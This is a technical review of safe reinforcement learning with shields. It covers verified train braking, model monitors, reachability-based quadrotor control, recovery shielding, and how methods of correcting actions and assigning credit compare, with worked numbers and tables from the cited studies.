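The safety statement covers every action the rule allows, so in a state where the rule allows no action, it is true but guarantees nothing. A shield that blocked every action would satisfy the statement, even though the real train would keep moving.

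Suppose a designer forbids full braking above 25 metres per second to protect the cargo, and the train can only brake fully or accelerate. At 30 metres per second, 450 metres from the end and with a guaranteed braking rate of 1 m/s², the shield blocks acceleration because the train would not have room to stop, and it blocks braking because of the cargo rule. The proof about allowed actions still holds, but the train is stuck because no action is allowed.

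Feng and colleagues therefore require a separate proof, which they call totality, that the rule allows at least one action in every state where the invariant holds. For the train, that action is full braking, and the shield applies it in place of any action the rule forbids. Unlike the safest action in the earlier designs, full braking is proved safe, as long as the bounds are correct and the train starts in a state where the invariant holds. The proof does not cover a train that starts 400 metres from the end in the example above.

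### Narrowing the bounds on the move

On a real track the slope varies, so the main train model replaces φ with f(x), the effect of the slope at position x. The designers don't need to know the shape of the track, but they do need a maximum F for this effect and a limit k on how much it can change per metre.

A good estimate of the slope at the train's position therefore bounds the slope ahead. Suppose B is 4, F is 3 and k is 0.0025. In the worst case, a train at 30 metres per second stops within 450 metres, and over that distance the slope's effect can rise by at most 0.0025 × 450 = 1.125 m/s². If the effect is at most 0.5 m/s² where the train is now, it remains at most 1.625 m/s² until the train stops. The train therefore slows by at least 2.375 m/s² and stops within about 189 metres instead of 450.

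The measurements contain noise. A reading taken at an earlier position gives the bound

f(x) ≤ reading + k × distance travelled since + margin for noise.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a margin of 5.6σ is too small only once in 100 million cases. Averaging n readings divides the margin by √n.

How many readings to combine depends on the track and the sensor. In one simulation, σ was 0.001 and k was 0.002. A single reading was accurate to within 0.006 m/s², but a reading from 500 metres back added 1 m/s² to the bound, so the train needed recent readings. In another, σ was 1 and k was 0.00001. A single reading was useless because its margin of 5.6 m/s² exceeded the already known maximum of 2.5 m/s². Combining a hundred readings reduced the margin to 0.56 m/s², and their age hardly mattered.

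The agent learns when to combine readings and how much of its safety budget to use on each new bound. This budget is the total probability that any of the bounds is wrong. Once the budget is used up, the train stops refining its bounds but stays protected by the ones it has. The whole run is then safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget. Unlike with a fixed threshold, this guarantee holds however long the run lasts, because correct bounds rule out an accident altogether.

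The agent must choose which readings to use without looking at their values. If each of 20 readings had a 1% chance of giving a false bound and the agent could keep the most favourable one, the chance of a false bound would be up to 18%. It also can't reuse a reading at a later step, because that reading may already have influenced where the train went.

### Four case studies

All the tests took place in simulation:

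- a train that travels up and down the same hill
- a train that meets a different track in every episode, tested with an accurate and with a noisy sensor
- a robot that has to find a bridge over a river at night
- an aircraft that has to avoid another one, which may or may not be following the rules for avoiding collisions.

The table compares agents with no shield, agents with a shield whose bounds stayed fixed, and agents with a shield that could use measurements to tighten its bounds. The figures are averages over three training runs.

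| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed bounds | Reward, refined bounds | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Varied tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| River | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed during or after training. Refining the bounds recovered most of the reward lost with fixed bounds. The difference was largest at the river, where a robot that can't narrow down the bridge's position may never cross. With refined bounds, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

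In the aircraft task, a radio call and an analysis of the other plane's path each provide evidence that the plane is following the rules. Each can wrongly indicate this once in 10,000 cases, which is far too often for a risk limit of one in 10 million per episode. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together only once in 100 million cases, so the agent needs both before it can choose a gentler manoeuvre.

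Larger budgets led to crashes in some tasks. On varied tracks with the noisy sensor, there were an average of 124 crashes in training with a budget of 10% per episode, and 0.3 with a budget of 0.1%. On the hill, there were no crashes even with a budget of 100%, so the bounds there were much more cautious than the theorem requires.

The simulators obeyed the assumptions in the shield's specification, including the noise distribution and the limits F and k. The absence of crashes is therefore evidence that the method and its implementation work, but it doesn't show whether a railway could supply correct values. Feng and colleagues argue that engineers can at least check explicit limits like these more easily than the assumptions behind statistically learned dynamics.

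### When the train stops matching its model

The bounds on the unknown quantities can only become tighter. This is correct if those quantities are constant, but rain can reduce the braking rate. Suppose the train has established a braking rate of 3 m/s² and accelerates for one more second with 237 m to go, as the table of distances allows. It is then travelling at 35 m/s with 204 m left, which is its stopping distance. If rain now cuts the braking rate to 1 m/s², the train needs 612 m to stop and passes the end point at about 29 m/s.

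The shield has no test for such a change, but the method it builds on, justified speculative control, does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer use two checks that KeYmaera X derives from the verified model. The controller monitor checks whether the model permits a proposed action, and the model monitor checks whether the last observed movement agrees with the model's equations. For example, if the model predicts that one second of full braking will slow a train from 35 metres per second to 32 or less, and the train is still doing 34, the model is wrong.

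The agent may choose only verified actions while the train's movements agree with the model, but it may choose any action after a mismatch. The restriction returns as soon as a movement agrees with the model again, although by then the train may be in a state that the safety proof doesn't cover. The algorithm also assumes that a verified action is always available. In the formal version, the learning process ends if there is none, but a real train would still be moving.

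The safety theorem applies only while the model is accurate, so after a mismatch it no longer guarantees that even the fallback is safe. The proof for braking assumed that v′ is at most −b. In the rain, v′ is −1 and b is 3, so at 35 metres per second the predicted stopping point, x + v²/(2b), moves forward at 35 × (1 − 1/3), or about 23 metres per second, when it should not move forward. Full braking may still be the best choice, but nobody has proved that it will stop the train in time.

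### Caution or exploration after a mismatch

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced the monitors and used the cautious response, starting a verified fail-safe action as soon as the model fails. This action is guaranteed to be safe only if the designers know how far reality can depart from the model and have left enough margin for it. Otherwise, it is a best effort. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) places the same condition on justified speculative control. For the train in the rain, enough margin would mean planning for a braking rate of 1 m/s² from the start, which would lose everything gained from the measurements.

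The case for caution is that an inaccurate model is often still roughly right. In the rain, full braking brings the train to the end point at 29 metres per second, while full acceleration would bring it there at 57. The mismatch may also be a single disturbance or a false alarm, since some monitors are stricter than necessary. In these cases, lifting all restrictions removes a shield that still works. The agent is also poorly prepared to take over, because the shield has given it little or no experience outside the modelled conditions.

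Fulton and Platzer argue that exploration is justified at this point because the list of verified actions comes from a model that has just failed. The list may include dangerous actions and exclude the one needed to avoid an accident. A car whose brakes have failed can still steer onto an uphill slope, but a model in which braking always works might rule that out. The agent also has to act in the new conditions to learn what works in them. But not knowing whether the fallback is safe is no reason to think that an untrained agent will choose better.

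The experiments don't settle the question. Fulton and Platzer simulated a car that had to follow another one without hitting it or falling too far behind. When the model was accurate, the policy learned with their method never crashed, while an ordinary one crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting positions. But their policy fell too far behind from 96% of the starting positions. In a second test, the simulator pushed the cars closer together in 5% of the steps, which the model didn't account for. Their policy then crashed from 5 starting positions and the ordinary one from 10,561. Most movements still agreed with the model, though, so their policy was usually restricted to verified actions, and no agent in the comparison kept to those actions after a mismatch.

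They also tried a compromise, in which the agent could still choose any action after a mismatch but earned a reward for returning to conditions the model describes. At the highest level of disturbance, 34 starting positions led to a crash with this compromise, down from 41. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

A year later, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) had the agent explore while it was still safe to do so. Their agent starts with several candidate models and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. It discards each model that an observation contradicts, and it prefers safe actions whose results will distinguish between the remaining models. For example, a train with plenty of room ahead could brake briefly to find out whether it slows by 1 or 3 m/s². In a car-following test where the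 strength of the car's response changed between episodes, this agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while justified speculative control had 204.

The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is correct and some action is always safe under all the remaining ones. Feng and colleagues' bounds extend the idea from a short list of models to a continuous range, which must similarly contain the true values. If observations contradict every candidate on the list, no models remain to rule out any action, so the 2019 algorithm, as printed, lets the agent do anything. A designer who wants the train to brake in that case has to add a separate instruction.

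## Robots with unknown dynamics and a backup controller

A train's shield can fall back on a single action, full braking, because a stopped train is safe. A flying robot can't simply stop, so it needs a backup controller that keeps adjusting the motors over many steps, even though its designers may not know exactly how the robot will respond. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a shield with such a controller and tested it on real quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors.

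### A game against the disturbance

Their model consists of known equations plus a disturbance, which stands for everything the equations leave out. For vertical flight, it is

acceleration = effect of the motors − gravity + disturbance.

The disturbance can depend on the quadrotor's altitude and vertical speed. The designers don't know its value, but they assume a bound, such as 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The quadrotor must not hit the floor or the ceiling, which is 2.8 metres up.

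Fisac and colleagues find the safe states by treating flight as a game. The controller chooses the thrust that keeps the quadrotor as far as possible from the floor and ceiling, while an imaginary opponent chooses the worst disturbance within the bound. V(x) is the smallest clearance if both play perfectly from state x onwards. The safe set is every state where V(x) is at least zero.

Suppose full thrust slows a falling quadrotor by 5 m/s² without disturbance. If the bound on the disturbance is 1.5 m/s², the designers can count on only 3.5 m/s². A quadrotor falling at 2 m/s then needs 2² ÷ (2 × 3.5) = 0.57 metres to stop, so at an altitude of 1 metre, V is 0.43 metres. If the bound were 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance would be 0.44 metres and V would be 0.56 metres.

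The learner can take any action while V is above zero. When V reaches zero, the safe control takes over and applies the thrust that raises V the most under the worst disturbance. The learner gets control back once the quadrotor is back in the interior of the safe set. If the bound is correct, the quadrotor never leaves the safe set, whatever the learner does.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes V by dividing altitude and speed into a grid and working backwards in time. This is similar to the earlier risk calculations, but it assumes the worst disturbance instead of using probabilities.

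### When measurements contradict the model

A wide bound on the disturbance makes the safe set small, but a bound that is too narrow invalidates the safety guarantee. Fisac and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance during flight from the difference between predicted and measured acceleration. This statistical model of an unknown function gives an expected value and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small near inputs with data and larger elsewhere.

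The new bound in each state is the range that contains the disturbance with 95% probability, according to the Gaussian process. The 95% applies to each state separately, not to all states jointly. The program then recomputes V and the safe set. This can take seconds or minutes, so the program also checks the old bound while the quadrotor flies. If the probability that the old bound holds in the current state falls below a threshold, the safe control takes over, even if the quadrotor is well inside the safe set.

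For example, suppose the expected disturbance is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The 95% range is −0.98 to 0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the expected value to 0.6 m/s² and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that the disturbance lies in the old range drops to 78%. With a threshold of 80%, the safe control would take over.

Taking over early helps because the bound doesn't have to be correct everywhere. Suppose it fails close to the floor but holds in every state where V is 0.3 metres. If the safe control takes over before V drops below 0.3, it can keep the quadrotor out of the region where the model is wrong. To use this result fully, the program would have to check the bound in all states with the same V at once, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points. The experiments therefore checked the bound only in the current state, which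 gives a guarantee only for the immediate future.

### Three experiments with quadrotors

In the first experiment, the quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller, which let it fall. The safe control applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. Over the next few seconds, the safe control intervened repeatedly, which slowed learning because these interventions provided little information about the learner's own commands. After about 40 seconds, the learner could make the quadrotor climb, and after 60 the quadrotor roughly followed the planned path between altitudes of 0.1 and 1.5 metres, without crashing at any point in the experiment.

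The second experiment tested the updates. After 10 seconds of flight, the program computed a new safe set, which took about 2 seconds. This set was too large because it was based on too little data. The measured disturbances came close to the limits of the new bound, so the safe control intervened several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a set between the first two in size, and no further interventions of this kind were necessary.

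In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that the model didn't include. Its effect was strongest at low altitude. With the bound check on, the quadrotor detected the discrepancy and stayed above the affected area. Without the check, it hit the floor several times, although the assumed bound of 2 m/s² had been large enough before.

The position of the fan probably helped, because the safe control still relied on the old model, which led the quadrotor up and away from the fan. If the disturbance had been strongest in the middle of the room, where the model predicts the most clearance, the safe control could have steered the quadrotor into it. The paper describes individual flights, so the experiments show that the method can work on real hardware but don't give a failure rate.

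### Robots with more than two state variables

The quadrotor's safety model has only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. A separate controller kept the quadrotor level. As *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) explains, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points, but the 12 that describe a quadrotor's full motion would require 10^24.

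Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, avoid the grid by training a neural network to estimate V before the flight. Their quadcopter flies through wind that varies from place to place in an unknown way. As the drone moves, the wind around it therefore changes over time. If the wind's effect changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per metre and the drone flies at up to 5 metres per second, the effect can grow by at most 1 m/s² every second. The network learns V for different rates of growth, and the drone uses its wind measurements to select the appropriate one. The researchers tested this in simulation and on hardware. The network makes larger models practical, but it only approximates V, and an error can make an unsafe state look safe.

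Faster computers may also help. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a program that uses a graphics processor to recompute the safe set at every control step. The paper leaves to future work a direct comparison with precomputed safe sets on a robot whose disturbances change during a mission.

### Checking the way back

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) start with a simple backup controller and a small invariant set, a region in which that controller can keep the robot indefinitely. The learner may leave this region as long as the backup controller could bring the robot back. The method doesn't compute the largest safe set.

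One of their tests is cartpole, in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical. The backup controller pushes the cart with a force that depends on how far the cart and pole are from their resting position and how fast they are moving. At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. It predicts the result of the learner's proposed action.
2. It predicts the next N steps with the backup controller in charge.
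3. If the whole predicted range stays safe and ends inside the invariant set, the learner's action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and the shield checks again at the next step.

Gaussian processes predict how each state variable will change, giving an expected state and a spread around it that the program carries forward from step to step. Suppose the pole's predicted angle is 8 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5. The shield allows for 3.82 standard deviations, so the angle could reach 13.7 degrees. That is too far, and the backup controller takes over. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.8, the largest angle the shield allows for falls to 11.1 degrees, and the learner may act if the rest of the predicted path also passes.

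Data from one state also narrow the predictions for similar states, so the agent doesn't have to try every action in every state, as it would if a shield counted transitions separately. Sensor noise and random disturbances always leave some spread in the predictions.

The learner practises mostly in the learned model, in simulated runs of 16 steps without a shield. The shield controls the actions in the real environment, which was also a simulator in these tests, and the resulting data improve the model.

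### What the lower bound assumes

Each time the shield allows an action, it has already checked a way back. If the next proposal fails the check, the backup controller can follow that route. The proof adds up the probabilities that one of these checks is wrong. With a probability of 0.0001 per step, an episode of 200 steps is safe with a probability of at least 1 − 200 × 0.0001 = 0.98, and one of 1,000 steps with at least 0.9. (The paper's results table gives the risk per step as 0.00001, but most of its bounds match 0.0001.)

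This bound depends on several assumptions:

- The robot starts in the invariant set, and the backup controller can keep it there.
- Small changes in state or action have limited effects.
- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, so the true movement lies within their stated margin of error with high probability.
- The predicted states follow a bell-shaped normal distribution closely enough.

In the paper's technical appendix, the predictions for the obstacle-avoidance tasks often failed statistical tests of the last assumption, especially beyond the first ten steps. The tests used 5,000 samples, enough to detect deviations too small to matter in practice. But the tests measure the overall shape of the distribution, while the safety bound depends on its rarest outcomes.

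The size of the predicted range is also a problem. In one dimension, 3.82 standard deviations are enough for a risk of 0.0001, but Cartpole has four state variables, and an ellipsoid of that size leaves out about 0.6% of a four-dimensional normal distribution. It would have to extend about 4.85 standard deviations to leave out only 0.01%. A state outside the ellipsoid may still be safe, so the actual risk can be much lower, but the proof as written doesn't establish the stated bound.

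### Results in ten simulated tasks

The tasks were two versions of cartpole, a car that must build up speed to climb a hill without hitting a wall behind it, four obstacle courses, two roads with a speed limit, and Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with two pairs of methods. CPO and PPO-Lag require no model and are designed to keep the expected number of violations low. Model Predictive Shielding (MPS) and its extension DMPS also use a backup controller but need the exact dynamics, so Goodall and Belardinelli tested them without any noise or disturbances. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced DMPS because backup controllers often ignore the task. DMPS uses a planner to find recovery actions that also make progress on the task.

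The table shows the average reward at the end of training, with the probability of staying safe in brackets. The first three methods had a safety probability of 1 in every task.

| Task | Recovery-based shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balance | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (1.00) | 188 (0.91) |
| Cartpole, move at a target speed | 31 | 43 | 65 | 152 (0.98) | 171 (0.81) |
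| Hill | 91 | 85 | 81 | −30 (0.995) | 73 (0.88) |
| Second obstacle course | 23 | −2 | 20 | 15 (0.94) | 34 (0.00) |
| Fourth obstacle course | 16 | −1 | 11 | 9 (0.92) | 33 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

The researchers report that their method earned the highest reward of the fully safe methods in seven of the ten tasks. Two of these were ties, and on the obstacle courses its lead over DMPS was well within the variation between the five training runs. Still, it matched DMPS in most tasks despite noise and disturbances, and without needing an exact model for its predictions. In the second cartpole task, however, staying fully safe meant earning about a fifth as much reward as CPO, which stayed safe 98% of the time.

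These figures leave out the accidents during training. The learning curves show violations early on, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated, but the paper gives no count. The algorithm also starts by collecting random experience before the shield is active. The claimed guarantee of safety at every step therefore applies only after this early period. At the end of training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield.

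On Hopper, the backup controller acted at every step because the invariant set was so small that the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable. The robot earned 1 point per step for staying upright but never hopped. The perfect safety score therefore shows only that the backup controller could keep the robot standing.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three related methods, identifies a common cause of such overcaution. The methods evaluate the learner's action by what would happen if the backup controller took over next. If a car could safely steer around an obstacle but its backup controller can only brake, the shield may stop the car even though the learner's plan was safe.

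### Where the backup controller comes from

Goodall and Belardinelli describe the dynamics as unknown, but used the simulators' equations to design the backup controllers. According to the technical appendix, they also used these equations to compute the invariant sets for cartpole and the hill. On the roads and obstacle courses, the backup controller brakes. For Hopper, they tested each candidate set with 256 simulated runs. Even if all 256 were safe, the true failure rate could be about 1%.

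The backup controller must be safe under the real dynamics, at least inside the invariant set. The shield uses the Gaussian processes to check whether the robot can return to the set, but not whether it will stay there. If the cart's motor is weaker than the designers thought, the shield predicts longer recoveries as data accumulate and switches to the backup controller earlier. But the invariant set stays the same, even if the motor is too weak to hold the pole up everywhere inside it.

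Fisac and colleagues reduce this dependence by designing the safe control for every disturbance within the bound and updating the safe set along with the bound. They still need roughly correct equations and a safe set to start from. Tonkens and colleagues also require a fallback region where the drone can stay even in the strongest expected wind, such as a docking station or the open sky above a city. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the safe set grows as data rule out possible dynamics. The robot explores only if it can return to the set under all the dynamics that remain possible.

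A backup controller can also come from earlier data or a simulator. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious policy obtained in this way. Their program adds the cost of any violations so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy takes over after the next action. The learner may act only if the total is below a budget. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, it may continue if the estimate is 5 but not if it is 7. (The actual calculation gives later costs less weight.)

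In the learned model, each simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, so training favours safe behaviour that earns more reward. The safety proof requires the cautious policy to stay within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. The budget limits only the expected cost, so a single run may still exceed it.

Some researchers train the backup controller itself. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that trains one against the worst disturbance at each step. Since a learned controller may have flaws, the method checks before each action that the robot can stay safe for a fixed number of steps. The method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the whole safety filter from a model that tracks its own uncertainty. The designers supply only initial data and a list of failure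 states, but the filter must keep the robot where the model's uncertainty is low enough.

In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) use no backup controller. If the model is so uncertain that no action passes the safety check, the robot immediately collects more data. A control barrier function, which measures how close the robot is to danger, guides this exploration towards actions that help restore safety. The researchers prove that this keeps the robot safe even if the learned model starts with no information about the robot's dynamics, but the method still needs a valid barrier function.

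## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, the designers need to specify the unsafe states and have some other knowledge before the agent starts. For three cases, the table describes only one of several methods: Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' budget shield for the limit on a whole run, Scarbro and Mangal's guaranteed shield for the aircraft, and Fisac and colleagues' shield for robots.

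| Case | Unknown | Needed beforehand | Allowed actions | Fallback | Guarantee | Does it hold during learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man and warehouse | how ghosts or other forklifts move | layout, recorded movements | those with a risk close to the safest action's | not needed, since the safest action always passes | none | – |
| Fixed dataset | transition probabilities | transition graph, recorded data | worst-case risk at most θ | all actions within κ of the safest | true risk of an allowed action is at most θ, except in the fallback | the program takes no actions while learning |
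| Shield rebuilt during learning | transition probabilities | transition graph | estimated risk at most θ | all actions within κ of the safest | none in the standard settings | – |
| Limit on a whole run | transition probabilities | transition graph or a minimum probability, samples from a simulator | choices that the risk budget covers | a safe choice calculated in advance | risk of each run stays within the limit | yes, once the samples exist |
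| Hidden states | current state, all probabilities | map of possible transitions and observations | actions that are safe from every possible state | none | no unsafe states, and the agent eventually reaches the goal | yes |
| Aircraft | position, how often the network misreads it | response to steering, labelled images | safe with probability β under every belief | none, the run ends | a minimum probability of a safe run, if the plane never gets stuck | not tested |
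| Train | slope, brake strength | equations, bounds on the unknowns | those that leave room to stop | full braking | no accident unless a bound is wrong | yes |
| Robots | part of the dynamics | rough equations, a bound on the rest | any action inside the safe set | backup controller | the robot stays in the safe set if the bound is correct | yes |

The fallbacks differ in how much they guarantee. The Pac-Man shield, the offline shield and the adaptive shield rank actions by estimated risk, so the agent always has an action available, but there is no fixed limit on that action's risk. The shielded Pac-Man usually won against one ghost but rarely against three. The offline shield mainly improved the worst runs. In one of five tasks, the agent was slightly less safe with the adaptive shield than with no shield.

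In the budget shield, train and robot cases, the designers prepare the fallback in advance, and the shield allows an action only if the fallback will still be available afterwards. Agents with budget shields stayed within the limit when there were enough samples, the shielded trains had no crashes in the main tests, and the quadrotor stayed off the floor even when a fan disturbed it. The last two cases, Carr and colleagues' agents and the taxiing plane, have no fallback. The agents never needed one because their map was correct, but the plane got stuck in about a fifth of its runs.

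Where a guarantee holds during learning, it relies on knowledge from a simulator, a map or a set of equations, not from the agent's own accidents. The train and the quadrotor do learn while they move, but they start with cautious bounds, whereas the adaptive shield starts with no useful bounds.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Since each team used its own tasks, these results don't show which way of correcting an action works best. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared masking, replacement and projection on the same tasks. Masking, also called pre-shielding, lets the agent choose only from the safe actions. Replacement and projection are both forms of post-shielding. Replacement exchanges an unsafe action for a safe one chosen at random or by a backup controller, while projection exchanges it for the nearest safe action. If a train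 may accelerate by at most 1 m/s² and the agent chooses 3 m/s², projection reduces this to 1 m/s², while random replacement may select anything from full braking to 1 m/s².

Masking is easy when the agent has a short list of actions. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues scale the whole range down to fit the safe part. If commands run from −4 to 4 and only those from −1 to 1 are safe, a command of 2 becomes 0.5. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so if everything from −4 to 1 were safe, the agent could still use only −1 to 1.

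In the main task, a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All three methods used the same safe set, and every state in it had at least one action that was certain to keep the quadrotor inside the set. The researchers trained agents with five learning algorithms, ten times each. The table shows the average reward after training for three of these algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

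| Learning algorithm | No shield | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

No shielded agent violated the safety specification. After training without a shield, the violation rate was about 0.95 for TD3 and continuous PPO but zero for discrete PPO, which also earned slightly more reward than its shielded versions. With the other two algorithms, replacement again earned more reward than projection, scoring −0.05 against −0.09 with DQN and −0.15 against −0.20 with SAC.

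Replacement did best on average, and Krasowski and colleagues found it the easiest method to implement for continuous actions. But each method came first with at least one of the algorithms in the table, and several of the differences are about as large as the standard deviations, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks. On the second task, balancing a pendulum, most combinations scored about the same.

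Projection probably did worse because it puts the agent at the edge of what is safe. From there, fewer actions are safe at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave hardly any. With SAC, the shield corrected 52% of the actions under projection and 5% under random replacement. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection with no solution, although the theory rules this out. The program then needs a backup controller or an earlier solution.

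The benchmark also compared random safe actions with a backup controller. The backup controller led to higher reward with continuous PPO (−0.27 compared with −0.39), while random actions led to higher reward with discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC. In a study of energy systems that Krasowski and colleagues cite, the backup controller did better. A backup controller is also more practical when time is short, because the program needs only one safe action rather than the whole safe set.

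All of this assumes a model that covers everything the real system can do. The benchmark therefore shows how corrections affect learning, but not which method performs best when the risk estimate is wrong.

### Which action gets the credit

When a shield changes an action, the learning program needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the program proposes that the drone near the wall fly fast, the shield makes it fly slowly, and it earns a reward of 1 for getting back to open air. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record this. The table shows what each way would record with a penalty of 0.5 for unsafe proposals. The last two columns give the quadrotor's reward with random replacement and the share of actions that the shield corrected.

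| Credit goes to | Recorded for "fast" | Recorded for "slow" | Discrete PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 1 | nothing | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | 0.5 | nothing | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% |
| The executed action | nothing | 1 | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% |
| Both, with a penalty for the proposal | 0.5 | 1 | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% |

If the proposed action gets the credit, the agent learns that proposing to fly fast near a wall is as good as proposing to fly slowly. This is correct while the shield is on, because both proposals lead to slow flight. Without the shield, the same agent would fly into the wall 40% of the time. This may be one reason some agents trained with a shield behave badly once it is removed.

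Crediting the executed action gives an accurate record of slow flight but no information about fast flight. If the agent initially overestimates the value of flying fast, no experience lowers that estimate, and the agent keeps proposing fast flight. PPO has a further problem because it assumes that the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy. If the shield replaces most of them, the record reflects behavior quite different from that policy's. This fits the result for discrete PPO, where the shield was still correcting 82% of the actions after training. TD3 can learn from actions that its own policy didn't choose, and the choice of record made little difference to its reward.

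Adding a penalty worked best on average, even though the researchers used a simple constant. They warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, since an agent can learn to avoid the penalty without doing what the designers want. Masking needs no such tuning when the agent chooses from a list of actions, because the agent carries out the action it picks.

### Choosing the safe action that helps most

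A random safe action or a fixed manoeuvre takes no account of the agent's task. The shield that Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, propose chooses among the safe actions by expected reward. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning in which the agent also learns a model of its environment and practises in it between real steps. The shield operates after training, when the environment may have changed:

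1. It checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe over a short prediction horizon of N further steps. If so, the agent carries on.
2. If not, the program makes a temporary copy of the agent's table of values for all the states it could soon reach.
3. It simulates steps from these states, corrects every unsafe action along the way, and updates the copy with the results.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the copy, or occasionally a random one. The shield checks this action too before the agent carries it out.

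The copy thus reflects that the shield will intervene again later. The program discards the copy after each step, because a move that is unsafe now may be safe a moment later.

Jin and colleagues tested the shield on two small grids. On the first, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. A shield whose fallback was to stop kept the agent safe but left it standing in front of the obstacle forever. With N = 0, the predictive shield sent the agent round in a loop. With N = 1, the agent reached the goal in 6% more steps than necessary on average, partly because of the random choices.

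On the second grid, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third time step. The simple fallback did best here because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. The predictive shield with N = 1 took about 6% longer. Jin and colleagues point out that the fallback's result was luck, since a detour would have been faster if the gate had opened at step 7 or later.

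Neither grid tests how well the shield copes with errors about safety, because the method assumes a correct safety controller that always has a safe action. The researchers show that the agent's choices become optimal if its model is complete, the obstacles don't move, and the prediction covers every reachable state. Moving obstacles are much harder to handle, because one that can move a single cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of either grid.

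The fallback with a tolerance κ also leaves the agent several actions, and Brorholt and colleagues' agent chooses among them by expected reward. However, it uses values learned under earlier shields, and in three environments its reward fell after the first update. A simulation like Jin and colleagues' might shorten such periods of lower reward, though nobody has tested this combination.

### Learning a shield from accidents

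At the other extreme, a shield can start with no model at all. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) build a shield as a table of catastrophic actions and the states in which the agent took them. The table starts empty, so the agent may try anything. After each catastrophe, the program adds the action that caused it, and the shield blocks that action in that state from then on. If every action in a state is blocked, a default policy takes over.

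The aim is to avoid repeating an accident, rather than to prevent every accident. Several agents can share a table, so a fleet of cars would make each mistake once instead of once per car.

The researchers tested this on a grid where an agent had to walk to a goal. The grid was safe in about 94% of episodes, and in the rest, lava covered some of the tiles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. It couldn't see the lava. It received only a label for the arrangement it faced, so what it learned about one arrangement didn't help with another.

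PPO with the table was the only method that reliably learned the best route. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move. A risk-averse algorithm had fewer accidents than the shielded agent, but only because it hardly moved either. Ten agents with a shared table learned about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables. These results are averages over five runs in an environment the researchers designed for this purpose.

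The program also identified the catastrophic action for the agent, which is often hard to do outside a simulation. In the one-way corridor that ends in a certain crash, the mistake is to enter, but the crash comes after the last step. If the program blocked only that step, the agent could enter again and have no allowed action at the end. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backwards to find when the accident became unavoidable, or having experts analyze the accident, as in aviation.

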